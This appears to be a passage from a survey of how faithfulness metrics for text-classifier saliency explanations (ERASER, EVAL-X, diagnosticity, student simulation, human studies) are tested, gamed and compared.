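Hsia and colleagues found two ways to pass the test with highlights that depend only on the predicted label. They counted a 10% drop from the model's accuracy to the evaluator's as detection.

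Their first method uses word counts. If the classifier predicts "positive", the method highlights the review's words that are most typical of positive training reviews compared with negative ones. The classifier was right on 92.5% of film reviews. Given ten highlighted words per review, the evaluator was right on 83.7%, which was just high enough to escape detection. With 100 words, it was right on 92.4%.

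Their second method is to search for a single word that makes the evaluator output the desired label, and highlight that word. Without access to the evaluator, one can train imitations of it on the same data and combine their votes. With four imitations, the evaluator's accuracy was 80.0% for ten words and 91.0% for 100.

"Wonderful" is typical of positive reviews because it is evidence of a positive opinion, and the evaluator is right to treat it that way. The first method's highlights are therefore not a code in the same sense as a pixel's position. However, they show only the evidence for the predicted label, not how the classifier reached it. EVAL-X can detect an arbitrary code, but a good score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Jethani and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the selected features support the label, so this failure matters most to people who use EVAL-X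 to measure faithfulness.

### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why researchers invent explanation methods and then test them with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If those scores represent quality, researchers can search directly for the explanation that maximises them.

They maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, using ERASER's sign conventions. This is the sum from the exploit, averaged over every possible number of highlighted words. Trying every word order for a 19-word sentence would require testing more than 10¹⁷ rankings, so they used beam search. The search tries each word in first place and keeps the best beginnings, up to 100. It then tries every remaining word in second place, keeps the best 100 again, and continues to the end of the sentence.

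The table shows the results for a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences. Lower sufficiency is better here.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Zhou and Shah also worried about Goodhart's law, since a search could find words that happen to change the classifier's output but aren't what it normally relies on. They found no strong evidence of this. The search also did well on average on other measures, and in the examples they show, it highlights words that express an opinion. They recommend using the search as an explanation method.

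This result differs from the one-word questions that Feng and colleagues produced because the searches had different goals. Feng's team only required the remaining words to preserve the prediction. Beam search also requires confidence to fall when the top-ranked words are removed, and removing a word like "did" is unlikely to lower it. Combining the two measures therefore offers some protection that sufficiency alone doesn't.

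Hase and colleagues searched for the highlights that scored best on each measure separately, and found signs that the measures can be gamed. They gave most methods the same budget, typically 1,000 runs of the network per explanation. Trying random highlights and keeping the best beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI, their strongest search reached a sufficiency of −0.02 for ordinary classifiers and 0.14 for classifiers trained on masked text, where lower is better. They conclude that the scores are easier to optimise when fragments are unfamiliar to the classifier, because it is easier to find one that sends its confidence to 0 or 1.

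### Does a deliberate exploit matter?

Someone could object that Hsia and colleagues' wrapper has to be built deliberately, and that cheating on a test doesn't show that honest results are wrong. ERASER's published comparisons also apply several explanation methods to the same classifier, so the developer of one method has no opportunity to install a wrapper. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection when Jain and Wallace inserted attention weights that no trained model would produce.

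The reply is correct in its narrow form. The exploit doesn't show that LIME's score of 0.38 on Movie Reviews is wrong, or that LIME's lead over attention isn't real. But it does prove that a classifier's behaviour on real texts and its highlights together don't determine its faithfulness scores. Two classifiers can agree on almost every review and have the same highlights, yet one can score 0.18 and the other 0.89.

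Large differences in scores can also arise when nobody is trying to cheat. On BoolQ, adding masked copies to the training data cut LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.52 to 0.36. A company that trained its classifier this way for an unrelated reason, such as coping with incomplete documents, would appear to have less faithful explanations than a competitor that didn't.

The scores are therefore least reliable for comparing classifiers. This casts doubt on claims that a training method has made a model's explanations more faithful.

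Comparing explanation methods on a single classifier is safer, at least when the differences are large. LIME had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than integrated gradients on all five datasets in the table on masked training, whether or not the classifier was trained on masked text. Smaller differences were less stable. Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME for ordinary SNLI classifiers (0.12 versus 0.20, where lower is better). After training on masked text, LIME had the better score (0.27 versus 0.31).

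## Do faithfulness measures agree with one another and with known answers?

ERASER scores each explanation twice for faithfulness, and the two scores can favour different explanations. Suppose a classifier gives the review "A superb film that is never boring" a 0.95 probability of being positive. One explanation highlights "superb" and another highlights "never". (The numbers are invented.)

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only it | Sufficiency |
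|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| "never" | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

"Never" has the better comprehensiveness score, because deleting it turns "that is never boring" into "that is boring". "Superb" has the better sufficiency score, because it nearly produces the prediction by itself, while "never" alone is not evidence for any label. Both scores are correct, because comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction depends on a word, and sufficiency measures whether the word is enough to produce it.

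### One highlight, several claims

Shanklin and colleagues proved that such reversals also occur when no word counts against the label. They compared ERASER's two measures with explanation infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues that treats token scores as predictions of how much the label's probability will fall when those tokens are removed. For example, if "superb" has a score of 0.12, removing it should lower the probability by 0.12. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

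Their example has four input features, which we can think of as words. The probability is 1 when all four are present, and removing a single word lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05. Each explanation in the table scores all four words, and its top two form the rationale. (Shanklin and colleagues use a 20-point score, which becomes a probability when divided by 20.)

| Scores for words 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
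|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | Words 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | Words 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | Words 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single word, yet it scores worst on both of ERASER's measures because the words interact. Removing word 3 or word 4 alone barely changes the probability, but removing both lowers it by 0.95.

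The proof shows that reversals are possible but doesn't show that they are common. In ERASER's published results, LIME had the best score on both measures for six of the seven datasets, so averages over many texts can agree even if the scores for single explanations don't.

In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared four explanations of one prediction, for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", and two faithfulness measures reversed the best and worst. LIME's explanation had the worst sufficiency but ranked first on the number of top-ranked words that had to be deleted to change the label. The leave-one-out explanation had the best sufficiency but ranked last on the deletion measure.

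Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight measures by the choices described earlier. The table shows the altered inputs and the response that counts as good for each measure. Faithfulness correlation combines its results with a correlation, and the other seven average theirs.

| Measure | Altered input | Response that counts as good |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation infidelity | Random changes | The output changes by the amount the scores forecast |
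| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | The output falls more for sets with higher total scores |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | The probability falls |
| AOPC | Growing sets of top-ranked features removed | The probability falls early |
| Prediction gap on important features | Top-ranked features disturbed | The output moves in either direction |
| Sufficiency | Everything but the rationale removed | The probability stays high |
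| Insertion AUC | Top-ranked parts restored to a blurred image | The probability rises early |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | All other features disturbed | The output stays the same |

Small differences in the last column matter. In an earlier example, highlighting "tired" gave a negative comprehensiveness, but the same change would have counted in the explanation's favour under a measure where movement in either direction raises the score.

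Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a highlight is ambiguous. It could mean "the prediction depends on these words" or "these words are enough", and a list of token scores has still more possible readings. On this view, the measures all compare an explanation with the model's behaviour but test different claims about it, so more careful measurement would not make them agree. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions to report about the choices built into saliency methods.

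Shanklin and colleagues' argument is convincing for "superb" and "never", where both claims are true. It explains only part of the disagreement in published scores, because the strange texts that deletion produces also introduce errors into those scores. A researcher who chooses to test the claim "the prediction depends on these words" still needs to know whether comprehensiveness tests it well.

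### Can the measures recognise a random explanation?

Chan and colleagues proposed testing a measure by how often it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. They call this its diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = P(the measure scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows which of two explanations, u and v, is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues made v a set of random token scores and took u from a real method, assuming that u would almost always be more faithful. The real methods were LIME, leave-one-out, two versions of gradients and two of integrated gradients. The researchers drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a convolutional network.

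| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network | Average runs of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether deleting the top token changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |
| Share of tokens deleted before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Correlation of token scores with the output as tokens are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Correlation of token scores with the output as tokens are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
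| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |

Random guessing would score 50% if there were no ties. The measure in the top row very often produces ties, because deleting a single token rarely changes the label for either explanation, and the test counts a tie as a failure.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest averages and took little compute. This is the best evidence for ERASER's measures, but it has limits. They prove that if fewer than 10% of the pairs are the wrong way round, the estimate is off by less than 10 percentage points, but they can't establish the true share. About a third of the pairs also used LIME or leave-one-out, which score words by removing them, much as the two measures do. Finally, a measure can rate a method's scores above random ones three times out of four and still be poor at ranking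 two serious methods.

The percentages also don't carry over to other experiments. In the similar test by Zhao and Aletras described earlier, both measures scored below 40%. In that test, diagnosticity varied more between datasets than between sources of token scores, and the best source depended on the measure.

### Wrong explanations that sound right

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) builds a harder test than random scores, which are easy to recognise as bad. It uses explanations that language models write in ordinary English, and edits a model in two ways that should lead to the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one version of the model represents her as a researcher and the other as a lawyer, so both should answer "No". An explanation that calls her a lawyer is unfaithful to the first version, even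 though it is fluent, on topic and supports the answer "No".

Seven measures were tested on two models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, with four tasks each. No measure was significantly better than guessing in all eight cases, and none beat guessing significantly on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The most reliable measure rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and in five cases this was significantly above 0.5, the score for guessing. Another measure, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.82 for Qwen and 0.28 for Gemma on the fact-checking questions, so testing it only on Qwen would have made it look excellent.

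Ties also affected the dots measure. Its score for Qwen fell from 0.82 to 0.01 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, instead of how far the answer's probability moved.

The test works only if the changes succeed. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the changes by stating the false facts in the prompt. They then checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. It did so nearly always for fact-checking, but less than half the time for a task about analogies between cities and countries. Scores on the analogies may therefore reflect failed changes more than bad measures.

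The design would also suit testing ERASER's measures, none of which are among the seven. One could train two classifiers to reach the same label from different words, then swap their highlights. A good measure should give each classifier's own highlight a better score than the one swapped in.

### Planted shortcuts

For highlights, the tests closest to this use planted words. Besides the single-token and word-order rules described earlier, Bastings and colleagues planted a rule in which one token determines the label only if another token is also in the text.

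They then checked which saliency methods ranked the planted tokens at the top. The table gives each method's precision on IMDb film reviews. Precision here is the share of the method's top one or two tokens that were planted.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: with another token | BERT: order | Recurrent: one token | Recurrent: with another token | Recurrent: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
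| Gradient, by length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, by average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The top two rows use the same gradients but turn them into scores differently. A token's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each number in the token's vector. Scoring tokens by the gradient vector's length found nearly all the planted tokens in BERT, while averaging its numbers missed most of them. Integrated gradients depended just as heavily on the choice of baseline. For a single token in BERT, it scored 0.99 with the mask token's vector as the baseline and 0.28 with the padding token's vector. Each figure comes from one trained model, so small differences mean little.

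On ERASER's measures, LIME beat gradients on six of the seven datasets. Here gradient length beat LIME in seven of the nine BERT comparisons. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the classifiers differ and ERASER may have reduced each word's gradient to one number differently. But gradient length also has no sign, so it ranks words that count against the label as highly as words that support it, which lowers its comprehensiveness score.

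Bastings and colleagues tested saliency methods, not measures, but their data shows how comprehensiveness could go wrong on a correct highlight. Suppose the invented token "zib" always means "positive", and the explanation highlights it in two reviews. (These numbers are invented as well.)

| Review | Probability of "positive" | Without "zib" | Comprehensiveness | With only "zib" | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
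| "A tedious film zib" | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| "A gripping film zib" | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The highlight covers the planted tokens whether or not the rest of the review supports the same label, but comprehensiveness is high only when the rest supports the opposite label. Bastings and colleagues inserted tokens into randomly chosen texts, so on film reviews the planted tokens and the rest of the review would support the same label about half the time. A perfect explanation method could therefore have low average comprehensiveness. Precision doesn't have this problem. When Bastings and colleagues repeated the test using only texts in which the planted token contradicted the original label, the results were very similar.

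### Do ordinary classifiers learn shortcuts like these?

Bastings and colleagues cite several models that rely on shortcuts. Some film-review classifiers rely on ratings such as "7 / 10", some models treat negation as a sign that two sentences contradict each other, and others treat words for social groups as a sign of a toxic comment. The rating example also explains why they planted rules with two tokens. A "3" by itself doesn't make a review negative, and the order of the numbers matters because "10 out of 3" is not a rating.

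Planted tokens are still much easier to find than most natural evidence. They predict the label perfectly, have no other meaning, and occur in one of every six training texts. In an ordinary review, the evidence is often spread over many words that each help a little. The precision of gradient × input in the recurrent network fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the rule involved a second token, and this test doesn't show how precise it would be if the rule involved thirty tokens.

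Classifiers also learn patterns that no highlight can show, such as the length of a review or how many words two sentences share. Bastings and colleagues left these out because a person could hardly recognise them from highlighted words.

Failing a test on planted data is therefore more informative than passing one, which fits Lyu and colleagues' view that such tests are necessary but not sufficient.

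### Data with nothing to find

Researchers can also do the opposite and remove every signal from the data. In their study of bias in explanations, Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. The classifiers had an F1 between 0.33 and 0.55, about as good as guessing.

Since no token or position carried information, a method's top-ranked token should fall on every position about equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, the departure was 0.15 to 0.24 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.53 with plain gradients. On the full stops and commas, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of ModernBERT's input.

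ERASER's measures did not reveal this bias. On sequences of assorted punctuation marks, all six explanation methods had a comprehensiveness between 0.00 and 0.01 and a sufficiency between −0.07 and 0.00. The classifier had learned nothing, so its output hardly changed whatever was deleted. Taken at face value, the resulting scores are terrible for comprehensiveness and excellent for sufficiency. Weak classifiers caused the same problem in ERASER's own results on BoolQ. Kamp and colleagues suggest using scores near zero as a check on the classifier instead.

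The known answer in this experiment is about the data, not the model. A network trained on random labels may still respond slightly more to the first token, in which case plain gradients could be reflecting a real property of the network. Kamp and colleagues reply that methods applied to the same model gave different results, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. But the results could also differ because the methods measure different things. Planted tokens avoid this uncertainty because the classifier's accuracy shows that it learned the rule.

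Kamp and colleagues also found that, for every dataset and classifier, the method that differed most from the others was furthest from an even spread over positions. They cautiously suggest that unusual explanations are more likely to be unreliable. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since a method far from an even spread is also far from any method close to an even spread. Agreement between methods is poor evidence of faithfulness unless the right answer is known, as *Order in the Court* argues. It found an average Kendall's τ of 0.43 between five saliency methods on a recurrent network and 0.11 on a small version of BERT.

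### Which faulty inferences apply to ERASER?

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes three mistakes researchers make when they test explanations, and ERASER is vulnerable to one of them.

ERASER reports agreement with people separately, as plausibility, which avoids the mistake of treating human reasons as the model's reasons. Ju and colleagues give an example of why this matters. They trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, then replaced the questions with empty strings. The model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases. A faithful explanation of those answers might well ignore the question, which any human annotator would consider essential.

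Another mistake is to blame the explanation method when a small edit changes the highlights but not the prediction. This relies on the prediction assumption discussed earlier, and the model's reasoning may in fact have changed. Ju and colleagues showed this with an extract-then-predict model, where they could see which words were passed to the predictor. They searched for edits that replaced about 10% of the words in a film-review sentence, kept its meaning similar and left the prediction unchanged. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found an edit after which the model selected entirely different words. ERASER doesn't compare highlights before and after such edits, so it avoids this problem.

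It is a mistake to treat a deletion test as the truth about the model, because the test is itself a way of scoring words. Deleting a single token gives that token's leave-one-out score, so comparing an explanation with the test may show only how closely the explanation resembles leave-one-out.

Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with three explanation methods for a BERT sentiment classifier: leave-one-out; Marg, which averages over likely replacements for a word; and HEDGE, which scores a group of words by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. The table gives each method's AOPC (higher is better) under three ways of altering the text.

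| Method | Top words deleted | Top words replaced | Unimportant words padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on tests that alter the text the same way it does. Ju and colleagues list DeYoung and colleagues among the researchers who use such tests, and conclude that researchers should not use them to compare methods.

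That conclusion goes too far. Deleting words directly tests whether a prediction depends on their presence, so a method that works by deletion deserves its good score on that test. Comprehensiveness also goes beyond leave-one-out by removing a whole rationale at once. But the objection does defeat the broader claim that one method is more faithful than another in general. To support that claim, the ranking would have to stay the same when the test alters the text in a different way. In the table, HEDGE comes last whether the top words are deleted or replaced, but leave-one-out and Marg swap places.

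## Do better scores make explanations more useful to people?

People might use a highlight to predict how the classifier will label other texts, find its errors, decide whether to rely on a prediction, or contest one. ERASER's measures involve none of these tasks. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that DeYoung and colleagues did not study how people respond to the explanations. The scores therefore don't show whether a better-scoring method would help people more.

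### Predicting what the classifier will do

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new text. An explanation can help with this even if it isn't plausible, but it must be faithful, and what it shows about one text must also apply to others.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations this way with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The classifier labelled sentences from film reviews and was right 81% of the time. One of their two tests had four steps:

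1. Participants study 16 sentences with the correct labels and the classifier's predictions.
2. They predict the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new sentences.
3. They study the original 16 sentences again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the output for the same new sentences again.

The new sentences came without explanations, because these would give away the answer. LIME's explanations, for example, include the predicted probability. The classifier was wrong on half of the sentences, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the correct label. In the other test, participants saw a sentence with the classifier's prediction and had to predict its output for an edited version. They did this first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

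Before seeing explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on film reviews. The table shows how much this changed, with both tests combined.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | −8.6 to 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | −7.7 to 11.1 |
| A similar example | +3.7 | −6.0 to 13.4 |
| Step-by-step edits that flip the label | −1.9 | −15.2 to 11.3 |
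| All four combined | +3.8 | −7.3 to 14.9 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but the intervals are so wide that LIME could have raised accuracy by ten points or lowered it by eight, so the study doesn't show that highlights are useless for text. When the classifier predicted people's income from a table of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points, the only significant gain among the ten combinations of method and data.

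One failure suggests why word scores may be of little help. The classifier gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the label to negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04, so nothing suggested that changing them would matter. Word scores also can't show how the classifier will respond to "devoid", which wasn't in the original sentence. Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations must separate the words a prediction depends on from the words that are enough to produce it, which is the distinction between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

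Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (*Explain, Edit, and Understand*, 2021) gave people more practice. Their 173 crowdworkers studied classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get only about 60% right on this task, compared with 89.8% for the BERT classifier, so participants could hardly rely on their own sense of which words matter. For each of 20 training reviews, they guessed the classifier's prediction, saw the answer with highlights, and could then edit the review and watch the prediction change. The researchers interspersed ten test reviews without highlights among the training reviews.

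No explanation significantly improved the guesses. The result for a simple linear classifier is the most informative, because its highlights showed the actual weights it gave to words. Participants who saw these highlights guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who didn't. So even indisputably faithful highlights may not let people predict the output of a classifier that adds up small contributions from many words.

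### Teaching a student model

People can study only a few dozen examples, but a model can learn from thousands. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore replaced the human participant with a second model, the student, which learns to imitate a classifier, the teacher. The value of an explanation method is

agreement with the teacher after training with highlights − agreement after training without them

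where agreement is the share of new texts on which student and teacher predict the same label. The student gets no highlights for the new texts, so a highlight can't pass on the label in code at that stage.

The teacher was a BERT classifier for IMDb reviews, and each method highlighted 10% of the tokens. The student, also a BERT model, learned to classify the reviews while being trained either to attend more to the highlighted tokens or to predict which tokens were highlighted. The table compares the results with ERASER's measures.

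| Highlights | Agreement, attention guided, 2,000 reviews | Agreement, highlights predicted, 8,000 reviews | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 94.9% | – | – |
| Random | 92.4% | 94.5% | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 92.6% | 95.0% | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Gradient, by length | 92.4% | 94.2% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% | 95.2% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
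| Attention | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

LIME had the best scores on both of ERASER's measures, which work by deleting words, as LIME does, but this student learned almost nothing from LIME's highlights. It learned the most from attention. Across all the students, the rankings by agreement and the rankings by ERASER's measures had an average Kendall's τ of 0.39.

This doesn't make attention the more faithful method. The teacher was right on 93.5% of reviews, so a student that judges reviews more accurately will also agree with the teacher more often. Highlights on generally informative words could produce that improvement even if the teacher had relied on other words. Some gains also didn't depend on the content of the highlights. For a recurrent student trained on 4,000 reviews, random highlights raised agreement from 71.1% to 75.8%. Highlights that only encoded the label, by marking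 the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one, raised it to 77.4%.

Attention's advantage did not appear with human students. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with highlights, then guessed the teacher model's output for 20 more. They were right 68% of the time with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights. With ten people per group, none of the differences was significant.

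These experiments used older classifiers, but researchers still use student models to test explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this test to question-answering models, along with a second test in which another model is given the explanations while judging. Explanations that put token scores into sentences with a fixed template appeared to help the judge, but the gains did not carry over to trained students, so even two automated tests of usefulness can disagree.

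### Finding a classifier's errors

A developer looking for errors needs faithful explanations, and plausibility can make those errors harder to find. For example, the highlight on "Posting" was valuable because it looked wrong.

Arora and colleagues tested something close to this by asking participants to edit each review so that the classifier became less confident or changed its prediction. Participants had three minutes and could not change the experience the review described. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but could not add a complaint about the staff. A successful edit therefore exposes a pattern that the classifier shouldn't depend on. The table shows the results for BERT on the test reviews, where participants no longer saw highlights.

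| Explanation seen in training | Predictions flipped | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Weights from a linear imitator | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same weights, plus lists of cue words | 31.6% | 23.6 |

Only the bottom row differs significantly from having no explanation at the 5% level. Integrated gradients raised the share of flipped predictions from 15.0% to 23.6% while the highlights were on screen, but participants did not retain the benefit. They did pay attention to the highlights. With LIME, 67% of first word replacements fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words.

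The linear imitator was a simple classifier trained to copy BERT's predictions, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of reviews. The lists contained its 20 strongest words for each label. They were the most useful explanation in the study, even though the imitator makes its predictions in a completely different way from BERT. The lists describe patterns that tend to hold across reviews, while LIME and integrated gradients describe one review at a time. ERASER can't measure this kind of help because it scores only explanations of single predictions.

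### Deciding when to rely on a prediction

Many studies found that people make better decisions when a model explains its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) notes that the model was much more accurate than the people in nearly all of these studies. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the model 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%. Anyone who always followed the model would have done better, so an explanation could raise accuracy just by making people follow the model more often.

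Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. In two of them, crowdworkers judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews with help from a classifier that was right on 84% of them. Each condition had about 100 people, who earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy. Everyone who had help saw the classifier's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw highlights from LIME.

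On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted words for the predicted label. The difference between the last two was not significant, and highlights did not significantly improve accuracy on book reviews either.

For beer reviews, the overall figure hides two opposite effects. Highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Since it was right on 84% of reviews,

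overall change = 0.84 × change when it is right + 0.16 × change when it is wrong

A loss of 5.25 points on the wrong recommendations cancels a gain of one point on the correct ones. Written explanations had a similar effect on questions from a law school admission test. But highlights don't always make people accept wrong answers. On book reviews, they raised accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes there were easy to spot, so people learned to be wary.

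To make the highlights more plausible, one of the researchers chose a short, convincing phrase for each label, regardless of what the classifier had used. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for LIME's highlights in the same display, but the explanations did not lead to significantly better decisions.

To help people decide whether to trust a prediction, an explanation has to look different when the prediction is wrong. A faithful explanation will do so if the classifier makes its mistakes for visibly bad reasons, but a classifier can also rely on a reasonable word like "superb" and still be wrong. An explanation that always looks convincing can't help with this decision. Some participants used the highlights to read faster, which doesn't require the explanation to be faithful or the reader to trust the classifier much.

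### A heat map that helps without explaining

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg advised against judging an explanation's faithfulness by how well users perform with it. They imagined a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would trust the model at the right times and make better decisions. But the explanation would be unfaithful, because the model didn't rely on the highlighted tokens.

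Suppose a classifier with two labels is right on 80 of 100 reviews, and its explanations highlight content words on those 80 and punctuation on the other 20. Someone who always accepts the classifier's answer gets 80 right. Someone who chooses the other label whenever punctuation is highlighted gets all 100 right, even if the classifier didn't rely on the highlighted words or punctuation. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful.

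The perfect version is unrealistic, because the program that draws the heat map would have to detect the classifier's errors, and a developer would use such a program to correct the predictions. A weaker version could easily exist. If a method happened to highlight content words when the classifier was confident and punctuation when it wasn't, the heat map would show people how confident the classifier was. Experimenters can guard against this by showing everyone the confidence score, as Bansal and colleagues did. Any further improvement from the heat map would have to come from something else, though still not necessarily from a faithful account of the classifier's reasons.

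The objection is much weaker against tests in which people predict or change the classifier's output on new texts without seeing explanations. People wouldn't learn which edits flip a prediction from random content words. The lists of cue words did help people do this, so the lists must have contained true information about BERT's behaviour, though not necessarily about how it computes its answers. Conversely, highlights that don't help may still be faithful, as the linear classifier's weights were.

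### Do people know which explanations help them?

Users' ratings of explanations may not reflect how much the explanations help them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78, but it improved participants' accuracy in predicting the classifier's output by only an estimated one percentage point. Raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, so the ratings had no clear relation to usefulness.

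Schuff and colleagues compared human ratings with automatic scores in a study of question answering rather than text classification. The systems answered questions from Wikipedia passages and selected the sentences that supported each answer. A public leaderboard ranked them by joint F1, which combines answer correctness with the overlap between the selected sentences and those annotators had marked. The overlap part resembles ERASER's plausibility measures.

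Seventy-five crowdworkers rated ten real systems and five artificial ones, with five people per system and 25 questions each. They judged, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between automatic scores and ratings were below 0.5. Among the real systems, the correlation between joint F1 and the ratings fell over time, from moderately positive to low or negative. Schuff and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, since developers had been competing on that score. The trend is at most suggestive, because it rests on only ten real systems submitted over several years.

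Even a firm finding that overlap scores don't match people's ratings would be evidence only against using the scores in place of ratings. If ratings don't show which explanations help people, the scores could still be a reasonable guide to usefulness. Researchers who care about a particular use have to measure performance in that use.

### What people read into a highlight

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs a faithful explanation, because arguing against a reason the classifier didn't use achieves nothing. A plausible explanation that isn't faithful can mislead people, as the bail experiment showed. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that even a faithful highlight can mislead people if they take it to mean something it doesn't.

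Research on how people explain behaviour distinguishes causal attribution, the account of which steps led to a decision, from social attribution, the purpose that an observer reads into those steps. When people learn that an extract-then-predict model selects words and then classifies them, they naturally assume that it picked out the important words before choosing a label.

Their example is a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was "disappointed that it's so short". Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but has also learned from human rationales not to select such words. It chooses the negative label because of "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the label positive, so a user who contests the reading of "disappointed" is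 disputing a word that did not determine the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for signs of the codes described earlier. They trained a classifier to predict a model's decision from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On IMDb reviews, it was right 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' model and 54.2% for FRESH, where chance is 50%. This shows that the information was available to the predictors, but doesn't prove that they used it.

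They list several claims that people might read into a highlight, including these:

- The marked text supports the decision.
- The marked text is enough for the decision.
- The marked text contains everything that informed the decision.

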